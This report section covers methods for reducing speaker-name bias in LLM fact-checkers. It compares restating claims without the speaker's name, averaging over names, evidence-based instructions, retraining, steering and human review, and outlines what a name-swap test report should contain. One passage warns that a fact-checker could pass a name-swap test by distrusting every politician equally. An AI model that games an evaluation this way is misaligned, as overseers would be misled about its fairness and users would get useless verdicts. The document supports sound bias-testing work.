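Claims that refer to their speaker need to be reworded before the model can judge them without knowing who made them. One example is Trump's statement about manufacturing in the 2020 debate, "I brought back 700,000 jobs".

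1. A model that can see the speaker, the date and the transcript restates the claim: "The number of manufacturing jobs in the United States rose by 700,000 between January 2017 and February 2020."
2. A separate request gives a model only that sentence and the employment figures. The increase was about 450,000, so the model rates the claim false.
3. The system then adds context for the reader, such as the fact that Trump was president in those years. This step can't change the verdict.

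If Biden had said the same words, the restated claim might have covered his years as vice president, and anyone comparing the two restatements could see why the verdicts differed.

Restating the claim can still introduce bias, because the model that does it sees the name. Ending the job count in February 2020 is generous to Trump, since it leaves out the jobs lost in the pandemic, while ending it on the day of the debate would be much harsher. A model that chose generous dates for one party's presidents and harsh dates for the other's would introduce bias before the blind judgement began. Developers can reduce this risk with a fixed rule for choosing dates, and reviewers can check the restated sentences, which is easier than working out why a model answered "False".

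Restating a claim without the speaker's name does not work for every part of the claim. "I brought back" implies that Trump deserves credit for the jobs, and no one can check that without knowing that the claim is about him. The dates also hint at his identity. The method takes at least two requests instead of one, and a bad restatement can introduce a new error. Support for the method comes more from reasoning than from experiments.

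### Averaging over names

Another approach is to ask the model about the claim under several names and average the answers. Suppose the model gives a claim a 48% probability of being false under a Democrat's name and 56% under a Republican's. With a 50% cutoff, the system would rate the claim true if the Democrat made it and false if the Republican did. Averaging gives 52%, so the system rates the claim false whoever made it.

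Swapping the real speaker can no longer change the verdict, apart from random noise, because the system averages over the same names every time. But averaging does not remove an effect that the names share. In the Spanish experiment, all three leaders' names lowered support, so an average over them would still be 0.13 below the result with no name.

Averaging over four politicians from each party takes eight requests per claim. For the 1.67 million fact-checks that Renault and colleagues collected from X, that would mean more than 13 million requests. All eight requests for a claim would also need to include the same evidence, so that only the name varied. Averaging works only for claims that any of the named politicians could have made, and for most of those, hiding the name takes fewer requests and reduces the effect more.

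### Instructions and evidence

Telling a model to ignore the source takes only one sentence, but it has had mixed results in experiments. It barely helped in the news experiment by Khan and colleagues. When Liao and Cao told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to weigh only the evidence in the article and ignore who published it, the gap between reputable and disreputable outlets fell by 89%, from 5.79 to 0.65 log-odds. Steering the model's activations cut the same gap by only 41%.

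Much of this may be because Khan and colleagues only told the models what to avoid, while Liao and Cao also told theirs what to use instead. Some of Liao and Cao's articles were also clearly better sourced than others, which gave the model a basis for choosing. Khan and colleagues' models had to choose between real articles about the same event, which may not have differed much in quality. Their larger models tended to avoid articles from right-leaning outlets even without the names, a preference about content that an instruction about names can't remove.

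Song and colleagues' shopping experiment supports this explanation. They gave five models pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a shop the model favoured and one from a shop it disfavoured. Some product descriptions left out the price the customer had asked about, and models sometimes justified choosing the favoured shop by reasoning that it usually had low prices. The researchers tried adding the same suitable price to both products. Separately, they tried instructing the models either that the shop's web address was unrelated to the price or that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap. The table shows how often each model chose the favoured shop.

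| Model | Nothing added | Same price added | "No relation" instruction | "Usually cheap" instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tülu-3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

The "no relation" instruction had almost no effect, perhaps because the models still had no price to use. The "usually cheap" instruction worked by replacing one bias with another. The equivalent for a fact-checker would be telling it that politicians from a particular party are usually honest, which would be hard to defend even if the developer knew exactly how much correction the model needed.

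Telling a model to ignore the speaker probably works best when the prompt also includes evidence and an instruction to judge the claim by that evidence. This is a guess, because the experiments used different models and tasks, and none of them measured true/false verdicts. Running both instructions on the same models, with and without evidence, would test it.

Liao and Cao's instruction lowered the score of a poorly sourced article under a reputable name from +1.58 to −6.67, as intended. But by their figures, it also lowered the score of a well-sourced article under a reputable name, from +4.87 to about +1.35. The model's probability of calling that source credible dropped from over 99% to about 79%. A similar instruction could make a fact-checker treat speakers more equally but also doubt more true claims.

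Giving models evidence improves their accuracy more than having them reason longer. In a Stanford study, adding summaries of PolitiFact's articles raised models' scores by an average of 233%, while using models that reason at length before answering added only 0.06 points on a scale from 0 to 1. But the summaries pass on any bias in PolitiFact's verdicts, and someone has to compile them and keep them up to date. They will help least with new claims in the last days of a campaign, when a model may have little information besides the speaker's name.

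Much of a preference may remain even with complete information. When both products had the same price, Qwen3.5 27B still chose the favoured shop about 94% of the time.

### Retraining and steering

Song and colleagues also showed how training can create a preference for a source. They used direct preference optimisation, a post-training method that shows a model pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely. The models chose between two products from shops with invented names. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs, three small models later chose that shop 70–75% of the time, even when the products were equally good.

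PolitiFact has rated a larger share of Republican than of Democratic statements false, so a model trained on its verdicts with the speakers' names attached could learn to judge claims by the speaker's party instead of their content. Developers can avoid this by removing the names, or by assigning them at random so that the claims attributed to each party are true about equally often in the training data.

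The same method can weaken an existing preference. Before training, the three models chose Amazon over eBay, Etsy or AliExpress 54–63% of the time when the products were equally good. After training on 5,000 pairs in which each shop had the better product half the time, they chose Amazon 50–52% of the time. When Amazon had the better product in only 20% of the pairs, they chose it 18–25% of the time, so it is easy to overcorrect.

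Only a company that can train the model can balance its training data, and it has to test the model again after every later round of training. AlDahoul and Zaki found that ordinary post-training unintentionally reversed OLMo-2's reaction to posters' jobs. It also isn't known whether balancing the data for one set of politicians would change how a model treats others.

Steering doesn't require retraining, and developers can adjust its strength. At a high setting, it reduced the gap between outlets in Liao and Cao's study from 5.79 to 0.23. But they applied it only to the reputable outlets, so it narrowed the gap by making the model trust those outlets less. Similarly, a fact-checker could pass a name-swap test by distrusting every politician equally, which would make it useless.

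### Sending close cases to people

A system can send a claim to a human reviewer when the verdict depends on the speaker's name or when the probability of "false" is close to one half. If 6.2% of claims were sent to reviewers, as in the worked example of a name-swap test, the requests on X would have produced about 430 cases a day. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take roughly 70 hours a day, and the answers would arrive too late for many users.

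The reviewers should see the restated claim without the speaker's name, since people react to names too. Professional fact-checkers often disagree, so review won't always settle the matter. When reviewers disagree, it may be more honest to tell the user that the evidence is unclear. Reviewers also can't catch a mistake that the model makes confidently under every name, because the system never flags it.

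### What developers test

The political-bias evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic have described don't include name swaps on factual claims. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions per topic that range from charged liberal to charged conservative wording. Another model scores the answers for five faults, including one-sided coverage and stating political opinions as the tested model's own. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

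OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but few responses concern politics. The grading instructions describe faults within a single answer, so a reply that cites export figures and calls Kitzhaber's claim false would look neutral. The unfairness would appear only if someone compared it with the reply Richardson got. The evaluation also excludes web search, although a name can affect what a search finds.

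Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test using 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as requests about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. An AI grader checks whether the model helps equally with both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 66% for Llama 4. But the requests in a pair are for different things, so the answers can't be compared with a single correct verdict. A model could write equally good essays for both parties and still rate claims as less credible when they are attributed to one party's politicians.

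Later updates kept the same approach. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports even-handedness scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated two weeks before the midterms, refers back to the 2025 evaluation and gives no new scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also covers political even-handedness and election integrity, and a document like that would be a natural place to publish a name-swap result.

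### What the law requires

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be politically neutral, and to be truthful when users ask for factual information. Fortune reported in November 2025 that companies across the industry were having to deal with the new rules. A model that rated the same claim differently for Democrats and Republicans would seem to violate both requirements, but the order doesn't require anyone to test for this. Companies can disclose evaluations to help show that they comply, and these could include a name-swap test.

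European law is similarly general. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to public debate and elections. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". It also has stricter rules for systems intended to influence how people vote, though these would probably not cover a fact-checker. Neither law specifically requires a name-swap test, so companies can largely decide whether to run one.

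### What a published result should contain

Readers need enough detail to judge a name-swap result and repeat the test. A report should include:

- the model's exact version, the dates of the test, the settings and system prompt, and whether the model could search the web
- the claims, how the researchers chose them, which ones they dropped, and whether each speaker could plausibly have made them
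- the full prompts, including the wording and position of each attribution
- whether the test measured true/false verdicts, grades, ratings or probabilities
- the number of claims rated false under each name and in the blind condition, with refusals counted separately
- the flip rate, alongside the noise floor for each name
- the number of flips in each direction, and the net directional effect with its confidence interval
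- the results of a positive control and of changing an irrelevant detail
- the model's accuracy under each name, and before and after any remedy
- the documents retrieved under each name, if the system searches
- the rules the researchers set in advance, and how many models, names and topics they tested
- a list of the claims whose verdicts changed, since one prominent claim can matter more than the average.

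A basic test is inexpensive. Testing 1,000 claims under three conditions (two names and a blind condition), with two runs of each, takes 6,000 requests. By comparison, Anthropic's even-handedness test uses 2,700 prompts, and AlDahoul and Zaki sent 36,000 requests to each of seven commercial models to test 800 claims with several controls. Detecting an effect as small as one percentage point would take about 4,900 claims, or roughly 29,000 requests, if the model is as noisy as the one in the worked example.
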